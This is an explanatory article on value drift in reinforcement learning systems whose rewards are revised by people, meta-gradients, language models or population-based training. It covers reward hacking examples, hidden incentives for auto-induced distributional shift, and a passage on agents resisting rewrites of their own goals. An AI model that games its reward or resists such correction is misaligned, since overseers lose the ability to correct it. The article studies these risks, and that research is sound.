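# Value drift in systems that optimise or revise their own reward

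## Optimising a policy, a reward and the process that revises the reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score for the results and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Most of its theory concerns how well behaviour improves under a fixed scoring rule. In practice, engineers rewrite the rule when they see it fail, and some systems now include software that rewrites it for them, using new human feedback, measured results or the system's own grades. Such systems are at risk of value drift, in which the objective that the system acts on moves away from the one its designers intended, without their having learned anything that justifies the change. Anyone who studies these systems has to find out both whether the rewriting eventually settles down and whether it settles on what the designers wanted, because the first does not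 guarantee the second.

On a video site, for example, software decides which video each visitor sees next, and the rule it follows is its **policy**. A **reward function** scores what the policy does, perhaps by counting minutes watched, and training adjusts the policy to raise that score. Minutes are easy to count, but the owners want something broader, such as visitors who think their time was well spent. This is the **true objective**, and the reward function only approximates it. To get closer to it, the owners might ask some visitors to rate videos and train a second piece of software to predict the ratings. That software is a **reward model**, a reward function learned from data rather than written by a programmer. Chatbot developers do much the same in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human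 Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps that developers repeat: people judge the chatbot's responses, a reward model learns to imitate the judgements, and reinforcement learning tunes the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

### Why designers revise a reward

A reward function may need revising because it rarely matches the true objective exactly, and hard optimisation makes the mismatch worse. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with exams. Marks normally track what a student knows, but a student under enough pressure to get marks may start cheating, and the marks then stop tracking knowledge. The paper also tests how often this happens to artificial agents. In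 small simulated worlds (grids, trees and randomly wired networks of states), Karwowski and colleagues drew a true reward at random, built a series of substitutes at increasing distance from it, and trained agents on the substitutes with more and more optimisation pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the pressure increased. Because the rewards were random, this figure doesn't show how often a carefully written reward would fail.

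*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a case much like the video site. The owners care equally about four quantities: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Because attention and screen space are finite, the model caps the sum of the squares of these quantities at 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The owners reward only revenue and engagement quality. If no quantity can fall below zero, the best attainable total is 20, with 5 of each. Software that maximises only the two rewarded quantities ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others, a total of about 14. A site that starts with plenty of diversity and well-being therefore gains for a while, levels off, and ends up below where it began. The paper also proves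 a general result for cases where pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and where some neglected quantity can fall low enough. In these cases, optimising any fixed reward that leaves out something the owners value eventually makes them worse off without limit.

The flaw in the reward does not have to be large, either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the real goal gives a large reward M, but reaching it requires the agent to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The substitute reward is correct everywhere except at an intermediate state on the way to the goal, where it gives M/20. An agent that maximises its average reward under the substitute stays in that intermediate state.

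Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make the case for revising rewards. They prove that a person who watches the results and regularly rewrites the reward to target whatever matters most at that moment can guarantee improvement until no quantity matters more than the others. The proof relies on strong assumptions about both the machine and the person. The machine must not waste resources, change the world faster than the person can react, or interfere with the rewriting. The person must always know which quantities matter most, so the model leaves out cases where the person is mistaken or persuaded into the wrong priorities, which cause much of the trouble with real reward revision.

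Reward models also become outdated as the policy changes. Developers train a reward model on the outputs of an early policy, then use it to score the outputs of later policies, which differ increasingly from the originals. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes over-optimisation to this shift, and reports that retraining the reward model after every few policy updates gave significantly better results on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

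### The loop as two updates

Once the reward can change, training consists of two alternating updates. With k counting the rounds, π for the policy and R for the reward function, they are:

πₖ₊₁ = improve(πₖ, Rₖ)

Rₖ₊₁ = revise(Rₖ, Iₖ₊₁)

The first line is the **inner loop**, in which the policy gets better at scoring under the current reward. The second is the **outer loop**, which usually runs more slowly and changes the reward using new information *I*. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the reward update in essentially this form for bonuses that designers add to a task reward. In that framework, *I* may include training progress, the current policy, the data it has gathered, learned models, feedback from people or AI systems, and the behaviour of other agents.

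The pair of updates is hard to analyse because I depends on π. The policy decides which videos people see, and people can only rate what they see. *PARL* (2023), by its own account the first work to do so, writes RLHF as a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation nested inside another. The upper level chooses a reward and the lower level finds the best policy for it, but the data for the upper level come from the lower level's policy. *SAIL* (2024) adopts the same structure for chatbots and argues that most existing methods for training on fresh feedback ignore this dependence. According to Casper and colleagues, the policy can come to produce more of a feature that the reward model overrates, and that feature then fills the next batch of feedback. The policy can also stop producing a feature that the reward model underrates, and people then lose the chance to correct the error because they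 no longer see examples.

**Reward revision** is any edit to the reward function, by a person or an automated process, while the system is still in training or in use. Bahrpeyma distinguishes this from a reward that varies under a fixed rule. For example, a delivery robot might earn points for approaching the depot before it has loaded and for approaching the customer afterwards. Its score for standing in a given spot changes after loading because it has reached the next stage of its plan, but the rule stays the same.

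The reward can be revised in several ways, which real systems often combine. The owners of the video site might choose a fixed measure, such as the share of subscribers who renew after a year, and search for the reward function whose trained policy scores best on it. This measure is the **outer criterion** for the search, though it may be a poor proxy for what the owners want. They might instead rely on human judgements and refit the reward model whenever new ratings arrive. They might let the system grade its own outputs and train on the grades, in which case grading errors can feed back into training. The agent's own actions might also determine what the reward becomes, for instance because the policy determines which visitors receive the survey.

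A reward revision that responds to evidence can look the same from the outside as one that nobody should want. Suppose a survey finds that viewers regret the angry videos they watched to the end, and the reward model marks such videos down. The reward model has moved closer to the true objective, which hasn't changed. Now suppose the policy starts sending its surveys mostly to tired late-night viewers, who rate everything highly. The reward model changes again and scores rise, but nobody has learned anything about what viewers want. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) distinguish a process that learns facts about the environment from one that the agent can steer towards a reward that is easier to satisfy. They imagine a child who will adopt whatever career a parent names, and who knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father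 "doctor". The child picks the career by choosing which parent to ask, and learns nothing from the answer.

### Value drift and its reference point

From here on, **value drift** means that the objective a system acts on moves away from a stated reference without new evidence about that reference to justify the move. Ordinary correction is therefore not drift. Nor is a plain Goodhart failure, because the objective stays the same. If the video site rewards minutes watched and fills up with cliffhangers, its reward has not changed, though an observer may feel that its values have. The optimisation has become strong enough to expose the flaw in the reward.

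Published studies measure drift against different references. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, compare a language model with a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in training. They put 550 value-laden questions to each checkpoint, have another model sort the answers into support, neutral or oppose, and define drift as the change in the average probability of each stance. When they fine-tuned one small model (Llama-3-3B) on a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38. Fine-tuning on a synthetic instruction set changed that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of support by 0.15. These figures measure expressed opinion, which may not match what a model pursues when it acts. The 0.38 rise is a large drift from the checkpoint, but it would bring the model closer to what a developer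 intended if they wanted a neutral chatbot.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) measures drift against the system prompt, the written instruction that sets an agent's goal. This reference has the advantage of being explicit, provided the instruction is clear. Some agents in the simulations produced messages in line with the assigned goal but still registered drift, which the paper attributes to ambiguity in the prompt. When the experimenters specified that the agent must use its entire budget, including stocks it already held, most models drifted about as much as before or slightly less, so a vague reference can evidently produce some drift by itself.

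The choice of reference matters more when a system revises its own reward. If drift is measured against the previous round's reward, a long series of small changes never shows up as a large one. Measuring against the true objective gives the answer people care about, but usually nobody can write that objective down, so researchers use substitutes such as held-out human judgements.

### Four meanings of "stable"

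Researchers call a loop or an agent stable in at least four senses, and none of them implies that the objective is right.

The loop may reach a fixed point, a state that one more round of optimisation and revision leaves unchanged. The best-developed theory of such points concerns prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) introduced the idea and calls a model performatively stable if retraining it on data altered by its own predictions returns the same model. Developers can similarly refit a reward model to the outputs of the policy trained on it. Fixed points need not exist. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) recalls a minimal example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction exceeds one half and 1 otherwise, much as a forecast of heavy traffic can lead drivers to avoid the road.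 Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Whether a loop converges depends partly on how sharply the data respond to each new model.

Retraining can also converge to a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem whose only fixed point is the worst model available. In a version with numbers chosen for convenience, deploying a model with parameter θ produces data at z = 0.75θ, and the loss of a model θ′ on data z is ½θ′² − θ′z, where lower is better. Retraining on the data from θ selects θ′ = 0.75θ, so the parameter shrinks by a quarter each round and converges to zero. But the loss of a deployed model on the data it has itself produced is ½θ² − 0.75θ², which simplifies to −0.25θ² and is highest at zero. Starting from θ = 1, this loss rises from −0.25 to about −0.14 and then to about −0.08. Each retraining lowers the loss on the current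 data but raises the loss once the new model is deployed and changes the data.

A bound on drift per round does not by itself limit total drift, because a hundred small steps in one direction add up to a large one. The total stays limited only if something pulls the system back. *Drift No More?* (2025) models the divergence D between a language model and a reference policy over the turns of a conversation as Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + gₜ(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ, where g is a systematic tendency that depends on the current divergence, η is bounded noise and δ is the effect of corrections such as reminders. If g becomes negative at high divergence, D fluctuates around a finite level, and the paper's experiments suggest that D does stay around such a level. That level need not be zero, and the model is not retrained between turns of the conversation.

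**Behaviour settles although the reward keeps changing.** The standard case is reward shaping, in which designers add a bonus to the task reward to speed up learning. A careless bonus can backfire. Bahrpeyma cites a simulated bicycle from 1998 that rode in circles to collect points for progress and never reached its destination. A safer bonus has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a number, the potential, to every state, s and s′ are the states before and after a move, and γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. When these bonuses are discounted and summed along a whole path, every potential cancels except that of the starting state, which no policy can affect, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Ng and colleagues proved this in 1999 for a fixed Φ, and that Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012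 to a Φ that changes over time. The guarantee is easy to lose. A 2015 method for turning any reward into such a bonus was found in 2022 to be capable of changing the best policy. Where the guarantee holds, it preserves the best policy for the task reward, even if that reward is flawed.

An agent that can rewrite its own goals might decline to, because it would usually expect a different goal to produce worse results by the standard of its current ones. This reasoning applies equally to mistaken and correct goals. It also works against Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy for imperfect rewards, which requires a machine that does not hinder the person rewriting them.

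## Reward functions found by an outer loop

Reward revision is easiest to analyse when the outer criterion never changes. For example, the video site's owners might judge the policy by yearly renewals, while the policy trains on a different score that the search can rewrite.

A policy trained directly on the criterion, renewals, would improve very slowly, because each subscriber makes one renewal decision a year and that decision gives almost no information about which of several hundred videos led to it. Training on a score that arrives after every video might produce a policy that wins more renewals, even though nobody cares about that score for its own sake.

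### The optimal reward problem

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) turned this observation into a formal problem, using evolution as its model. Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, but no animal can count its descendants before learning what to do. Instead, animals are born finding certain things rewarding, including food and, it seems, exploration. The paper cites experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and crossed electrified grids to reach new ones. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to other things they want.

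The formal version has a learner A, a set of reward functions it could learn from, a range of environments it might face, and a fitness function F that scores the history h of its whole life. The optimal reward function is

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)], where h is the life A leads when it learns from r

The expectation E averages over the environments. F is the outer criterion, and the agent trains on it only if the search selects it. A learner with unlimited data and computing power could do no better than to train on F, but a limited learner sometimes does better with a different reward, so the best reward depends on the learner as well as the task. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, describes the early results as showing that a well-chosen reward can partly make up for limited computing resources.

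Rajendran, Lewis and colleagues (2020) show in *How Should an Agent Practice?* that the best reward can depend on what the learner already knows. Their agent lives in a corridor of eight cells with trash at the left end and a bin at the right, and each delivery to the bin earns 1 point. The points count only in "matches". Before each match the agent practises for three episodes on a learned reward, which an outer loop adjusts to improve the match score. The researchers paused the agent's learning at match 1 and again at match 200, and let the practice reward converge each time. At match 1 the practice reward was highest towards the bin. By match 200 the agent could already deliver one load, and when its hands were empty the reward was highest at the trash end, which taught it to go back for more.

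The practice reward had moved from one end of the corridor to the other, but the outer criterion for success had stayed the same. Comparing an old reward with a new one is therefore a poor way to detect value drift in such a system. Comparing the trained policy with the outer criterion is more useful.

Rajendran and colleagues also tested whether the outer loop contributed to the agent's improvement. In the video game Pong, their agent practised against a wall for 3,000 time steps after every match, and over ten runs it improved faster per match than an agent that only played matches. An agent that practised on a fixed random reward did very badly. In a version of Pac-Man, an agent trained with a simpler method, practising on a prediction of the match reward, learned much faster at first but ended up performing slightly worse than one that practised on the learned reward.

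### The meta-gradient

The first searches for good rewards were exhaustive. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) proposed an early form of the idea, which required training an agent on each candidate reward. That limits the search to very simple rewards, such as a liking for certain objects. *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010) instead computed how an agent's fitness changes with its reward function, so that each trial shows which way to adjust the reward. Later work calls this rate of change the **meta-gradient**.

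Let θ be the adjustable numbers in the policy and η those in the learned reward. Write J_η(θ) for the learned reward that the policy expects to collect, and J(θ) for its expected score on the outer criterion. In one step of the inner loop, with step size α, the policy moves uphill on the learned reward:

θ′ = θ + α ∇_θ J_η(θ)

The outer loop then scores the updated policy, J(θ′). The learned reward does not appear in J and can influence the score only by having changed the policy. The chain rule of calculus therefore gives

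dJ(θ′)/dη = ∇J(θ′) · dθ′/dη, with dθ′/dη = α ∂/∂η [∇_θ J_η(θ)]

The factor ∇J(θ′) is the direction the policy should move to score better on the criterion. The factor dθ′/dη describes how a small change in the reward would have changed the policy's step. If the two point the same way, the outer loop increases η, and otherwise it reduces η.

A case with two actions can be worked by hand. A policy picks action A with probability p = sigmoid(θ) and action B otherwise. The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability and equals one half at θ = 0. The outer criterion is the true reward, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. The learned reward is η for A and 0 for B.

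The policy expects a learned reward of ηp. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so one step moves the policy to θ′ = θ + αηp(1 − p), and dθ′/dη = αp(1 − p). Writing p′ for the new probability of A, the outer criterion has slope p′(1 − p′), and the meta-gradient is

dJ/dη = p′(1 − p′) × αp(1 − p)

With θ = 0, η = 0 and α = 1, the policy has not moved yet and both slopes are 0.25, so the meta-gradient is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The outer loop correctly raises the reward for A.

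Now suppose that every new agent starts at θ = 0 and takes a single step. It then picks A with probability sigmoid(η/4), which is 73% when η is 4, 88% when η is 8 and 99.3% when η is 20. A larger η always raises this probability, so the meta-gradient stays positive and η grows without limit, though more and more slowly. Newly trained agents come to pick A almost every time, even though the reward function keeps changing. A learned reward of 20 for an action worth 1 is a large exaggeration, but it helps an agent that has only one step in which to learn, and A is still the better action.

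### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, applied the same reasoning to neural networks. A "lifetime" is one agent's whole training run and contains many episodes of a task. The outer criterion is the total task reward over the lifetime, with later rewards discounted, averaged over randomly chosen tasks and random starting policies. The agent trains only on the learned reward. A recurrent neural network computes that reward from everything that has happened in the lifetime so far, so it can reward the agent's first visit to a room but not its tenth.

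The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Start with a random reward network η and a second network φ, which estimates how much task reward the rest of the lifetime will bring.
2. Draw a task and a fresh random policy θ.
3. Let the policy act for a short stretch, between 4 and 16 time steps in the experiments, and then move θ uphill on the learned reward. Do this N times, with N = 5.
4. Update η by the meta-gradient, which is the average of G · ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) · ∇_η θ. Here G is the task reward from that point to the end of the lifetime, ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) is the change in the policy that would make the chosen action more likely, and ∇_η θ is the effect of the reward on the policy.
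5. Update φ so that its estimate moves closer to the task reward actually received plus its own estimate for the time after that.
6. Keep the updated policy and go back to step 3 until the lifetime ends. Then discard the policy, keep η and φ, and go back to step 2. Stop when η converges.

Steps 4 and 5 approximate the effect of the reward, because calculating it exactly would mean tracing it through thousands of policy updates, which is infeasible. The algorithm traces it through five updates and relies on φ for the rest. Such approximations can bias the outer loop. Zheng and colleagues ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the reward network 200,000 times. They also passed the network's output through the arctangent function, which keeps every reward between about −1.57 and 1.57, preventing the endless growth in the two-action example.

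The tests trained new agents on the learned rewards in four small grid worlds and averaged the results over 30 random seeds. In the first world, an invisible goal lay somewhere in four rooms and stayed there for an agent's lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged agents to visit new places until they found the goal, and then to go straight back to it. Agents learned faster with it than with the task reward alone or with a standard bonus for rarely visited places, which kept encouraging exploration after the goal had been found.

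The second world was a five-by-five room with three objects, whose values changed from one lifetime to the next. Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. A sensible plan over 50 episodes was to avoid B, try A and C once each, and then stick with the better one. Agents trained on the learned reward nearly followed this plan. When A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1, the agent went to A in the first episode, C in the second and A again in the third. In a harder version, the objects were locked in boxes and the agent first had to fetch a key, which the task reward did not encourage. Agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box, whereas those trained on the learned reward again explored close to optimally.

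The fourth world is the most relevant to value drift. One of A and C was worth 1 and the other −1, and the values swapped every 250 episodes in a lifetime of 1,000. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward turned negative for the behaviour that was still earning the most task reward. The agent's choices became more random, and it adapted quickly after the swap. Someone comparing the learned reward with the task reward during those few episodes would see the system punishing correct behaviour, and might well diagnose drift. Over the whole lifetime, however, the agent gained more task reward by adapting quickly than it lost through the more random choices.

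That result depended on evaluating performance over whole lifetimes. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the lifetime total with the return from a single episode, performance fell in three of the four worlds, because an episode spent testing a bad object then counted only as a loss. Performance also fell substantially when the reward network lost access to the lifetime history. Neither change altered the inner learner.

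A learned reward can also work for agents unlike the one it was trained with. The rewards from the three-object room still worked for agents whose left/right and up/down controls were reversed, agents with four extra diagonal moves, and agents that used a different learning algorithm. A competing method that transfers a trained policy did better when nothing changed, but generalised poorly to reversed controls. If a flawed reward transferred as easily, the new agents would inherit its flaw. In these toy environments, however, the task reward was exactly what the designers wanted, so the experiments don't test what happens when it is mistaken.

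### Changing the objective during a single lifetime

An agent that learns only once has no later lifetime in which to repair a bad revision. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) describes a cautious form of revision, in which the agent learns the discount factor, which sets how much future points count, but does not change the game's points. After each update, the agent checked the new policy on a separate sample of play, using a discount factor that the designers had fixed in advance.

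Changing the discount factor during training changes the objective, which makes the agent's estimates of future reward outdated. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the agent the current discount factor as an extra input. They tested the method on 57 Atari games, with scores scaled so that 100% is human performance. The median score was 211.9% with a fixed discount factor and 267.9% with a learned one. Without the extra input, the learned version scored only 183%, worse than not adapting. So even revisions judged by a fixed criterion can lower performance if the inner learner can't adjust to them.

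Two years later, *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2020) used a neural network to learn much more of the objective. Most reinforcement learning algorithms compute a target, a number summarising how well things went after a given moment, and adjust the agent's estimates and policy to match. Here, a network with parameters η takes a stretch of play as input and outputs the target. The agent makes five updates towards the learned targets, a conventional algorithm scores the updated agent on later play, and the meta-gradient adjusts η. The agent then continues without restarting.

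In separate runs of 16 billion frames on the same 57 games, the system learned more slowly than a conventional agent at first but ended with a clearly higher median score. This result required limits on what the network could produce. A version in which the network produced the whole loss function, the quantity that training reduces, performed poorly on all eight games tested. Xu and colleagues suspect that such a network can at any moment produce a loss that misdirects the agent, whereas a target at least gives the agent something to move towards. They also penalised targets that were inconsistent from one moment to the next. A penalty weight of 0.1 helped greatly, a weight of 1 was too strong, and removing the penalty made learning worse and less stable.

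The learned targets kept changing throughout training and moved far from the outer loop's conventional targets, except in Pong. The final scores give little reason to call this harmful, but the agent was no longer training on an objective that its designers had written or could easily read.

The two-action example also has a different result when the policy carries over. As the agent's probability p of choosing A approaches 1, both slopes in the meta-gradient shrink towards zero and η stops rising. For small steps, with an outer step size β, the two updates keep η² close to β(2p − 1). With β = 1, η therefore levels off near 1, which matches the true payoff, but with β = 0.25 it would level off near 0.5. The final value of the reward depends on the training process as well as the task, so it shouldn't be read as the system's estimate of what A is worth.

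### Revisions that cannot change the best policy

The rewards above can turn into almost anything, and only the outer criterion keeps them useful. Designers can also restrict the revisions themselves, for example to the potential-based bonuses of the previous section, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which leave the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, also proved that if a bonus lacks this form (and does not simply rescale the reward by a positive factor), there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy look best. A designer who knows a lot about the environment may find another bonus that preserves the best policy there, but nobody can guarantee that it will do so in general.

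A bonus that rewards progress without penalising retreat lacks this form, and an agent can keep collecting it by moving back and forth, much as the simulated bicycle collected points by riding in circles. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of hand-made bonuses to this kind of mistake, and describe ways to build a safe Φ from the distance to a goal or from a list of subgoals.

In the two-action example, both actions start in the same state and end the episode, so any potential-based bonus adds the same amount to each and cannot change the choice between them. Raising η from 1 to 20 does not change the choice either, because it only rescales the reward. Lowering η below zero is in neither safe class and makes B the better action.

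The theorem concerns the optimal policy, so it offers less to a limited learner, which may never find that policy. A badly chosen Φ can misdirect exploration throughout training. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) therefore treats invariance as only one of three properties a designed reward should have. It should also be interpretable to people and give the learner informative signals. The thesis starts with rewards that an expert designs once, moves to rewards that the expert adapts to the learner's current policy, and ends with an agent that designs its own rewards during training without an expert. Each step reduces human control to make the reward suit the learner better.

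### Discovered learning rules and rewards written by language models

By 2025, researchers were using meta-gradients well beyond grid worlds. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) used them to learn a complete update rule from the combined experience of many agents in many environments. A network takes an agent's recent experience and outputs targets for the agent's policy and for a set of predictions, whose meaning was learned in training rather than specified by the researchers. The resulting rule beat existing hand-designed rules on the Atari benchmark and did well on benchmarks that were not used to discover it. The outer loop changes how agents learn from the task reward but leaves the reward itself fixed. This is safer than changing the reward, though the agents still learn by a rule that people did not write.

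An outer loop can also use a language model, rather than gradients, to revise the reward function. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a description of a task, and asked it to write reward functions as short programs. They trained an agent on each program and used a task score chosen in advance to select the best one. GPT-4 then received a summary of how each component of that reward had behaved during training and wrote improved versions. The resulting rewards outperformed ones written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, many of them in robot control.

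A language model can make large changes to a reward function at once, such as adding a term for keeping a robot's wrist steady or deleting one that turned out to be useless. A meta-gradient would reach such changes only through many small steps, if at all. The result is also a program that people can read, which is an advantage over a reward encoded in a network's weights. But reading it won't necessarily reveal how a strong optimiser will exploit it, since programmers fail to foresee this even in rewards they wrote themselves. *Eureka* can also take written comments from a person between rounds. The search then depends on that person's judgement, which may change from round to round, and not only on a score fixed in advance.

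### When the outer criterion is only a proxy

The fixed criterion limits drift in all these systems. If a learned reward begins to favour useless behaviour, the policies trained on it score worse on the criterion, which gives the outer loop a signal to change the reward back. How well this works depends on the step sizes, the approximations in the gradient and the learner's ability to keep up with the changing reward. The correction is also only towards the criterion, which may differ from the true objective.

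Suppose the outer criterion in the two-action example wrongly credits B with 2 points while A still gets 1. The policy's outer score is now 2 − p, and the first meta-gradient is −0.0625, the same size as before but with the opposite sign. The outer loop pushes η below zero, and new agents settle on B as smoothly as earlier agents had settled on A. The learning curves would not show the error, because they plot the mistaken score.

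On the video site, cliffhangers around the renewal date might persuade people to stay for another year. The search would then find a reward for cliffhangers without a programmer having to write one, because policies trained on it win more renewals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's warning about rewards that leave out something people value therefore applies to the outer criterion too. The outer loop may even make matters worse, because its purpose is to help a limited learner score higher than it otherwise could. A weak learner trained directly on the flawed criterion might never have discovered that it could use cliffhangers.

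Xu and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the fixed settings in their outer criterion should ideally be a good proxy for the agent's true objective, and that in practice this means picking reasonable values. Their results show that the choice can matter even when the agent is free to adapt. When games started from positions reached by human players, agents with a learned discount factor had a median score of 233.2% when the fixed outer value was 0.99 and 267.9% when it was 0.995. When games started in the usual way, the two scores were close, at 280.9% and 275.5%.

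A designer who notices a flaw in the outer criterion can rewrite it, but then needs some further standard to judge the revision. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, instead asks how an agent could come up with new objectives by itself, as people do. He proposes a higher-order objective defined by features of the agent rather than by an external task, and his main example is the agent's expected prediction error. The formula can stay the same, but the score it gives a particular goal will change as the agent learns to predict better. Such an agent might be more flexible than any described above, but designers could no longer use a fixed external criterion to detect when its goals had gone wrong.

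## Incentives that appear when an outer loop is added

An outer loop can also change what a system pursues without editing the reward. Suppose the video site rewards its software for predicting which video each visitor will click. The software can score higher by learning visitors' tastes, or by changing who visits, for instance by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. Ordinary training may never find the second method, because it adjusts each prediction using only the click that follows. But if the owners train many copies at once and keep the ones with the best scores, they may keep one that drives people away.

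Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They use **auto-induced distributional shift** to mean a change in a system's input data that the system's own behaviour causes. If a crash-prediction system trained on summer data is used on snowy roads, its input data also shifts, but the weather causes that change. A collision alarm causes a beneficial shift when drivers hear it and avoid the crash it predicted. A system can also cause a harmful shift. In one set of hospital data, asthma patients appeared to be at lower risk from pneumonia, but only because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a system trained on that data predicted low risk and the hospital treated these patients less as a result, they would be in danger.

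### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three properties of incentives that people often confuse. An incentive for some behaviour is **present** if the behaviour would raise the system's score. It is **revealed** to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance, and otherwise it is hidden. It is **pursued** if the learner actually behaves that way. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it has too little capacity, has seen too little data or has been unlucky.

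A training method can hide an incentive, meaning that the incentive exists but the model can't learn to exploit it. Memorising the answers to a benchmark would raise a model's score, for example, but developers keep those answers out of training. Similarly, training a recommender on old records hides the incentive to change users, because nothing the recommender does can alter those records. Someone who changes the training method to get better results may remove this protection without noticing.

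Software with no incentive to change people's tastes may still change them by accident, because hiding an incentive does not forbid the behaviour. Rewarding the software for keeping tastes fixed would be a stronger measure but often a worse one, because the software could then score higher by keeping people away from good arguments that might change their minds.

### Population-based training

The outer loop in most of these experiments is **population-based training** (PBT), a method from 2017 that combines ordinary training with a simple form of evolution.

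1. Start a population of learners with different settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the policy.
2. Let every learner train separately for T steps. T is called the interval.
3. Score each learner.
4. Replace the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. The copies include everything the learners have learned as well as their settings.
5. Change the settings of all the learners slightly at random, and go back to step 2.

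Population-based training (PBT) both chooses settings and copies learned behaviour between learners many times in a single training run, whereas many other outer loops choose only the settings. If one learner happens to pick up a habit that raises its score, the habit can spread through the population even when the inner loop would never have taught it.

### A game against one's own past

Krueger and colleagues tested whether PBT reveals hidden incentives by building a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and the one before.

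| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent 1/2 more now than cooperating, whatever it did last time, but lowers its next reward by 1. An agent that always defects earns −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. With a discount factor γ, cooperating gives the higher discounted return when γ is above 1/2.

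The experimenters set the discount factor γ to zero, so the agent should maximise only its present reward and defect. Cooperation therefore counts as a failure. Short-sightedness is useful in a system that shouldn't reshape its own data, because reshaping the data can improve only later scores, which a short-sighted learner isn't optimising.

Agents trained by the inner loop alone almost always defected, as intended, but they often cooperated when population-based training (PBT) was added as an outer loop. The learners start with random policies, so some cooperate more than others, and PBT scores each one by its reward on the last step of the interval. A learner that has cooperated throughout a long interval earns 0 on that step, and one that has defected throughout earns −1/2, so PBT replaces the defector with a copy of the cooperator. The inner loop keeps pushing the copies back towards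 defection, so the outcome depends on which process is stronger.

Populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners gave different results. PBT produced much cooperation only when the population was large enough and the interval was short enough. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for PBT to copy, and a short interval gives PBT more chances to copy it.

The table of rewards was the same in both kinds of run, so the written reward shows no drift. But the designers wanted an agent that maximises its present reward, and the system moved to a different objective. An audit that compared only the reward code before and after would have missed the change.

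The same result appeared in a second test that didn't involve a strategic game. A learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and the best prediction for both is zero. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes all the variance in the other on the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds a little over 0.25 to the expected squared error now, so it reduces total error in the long run if the variance it removes is larger than that. Ordinary training settled on predicting zero for both numbers. Population-based training (PBT) with large populations often selected learners that predicted one number less accurately, which made the other easier to predict.

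### Two ways to reveal the incentive

Cooperation appeared even when the PBT interval was a single step, so it can't be explained entirely by PBT judging learners over a longer period than the inner loop does. An example adapted from Krueger and colleagues shows another possible cause.

In a simple example, five cooperating learners each earn 0, and an outer loop copies the best learner over the worst after every step. One learner switches to defection and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over a second learner. On the next step, the original defector earns −1/2 because it also defected on the previous step, while the new defector earns 1/2 because the learner it replaced had cooperated. The outer loop copies the new defector over the old one, which changes nothing. A step later, both defectors earn −1/2 and the cooperators still earn 0, so the outer loop starts to copy cooperation back.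 Defection never takes over, even though the outer loop judges learners on only one step at a time, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, and its current reward includes the benefit.

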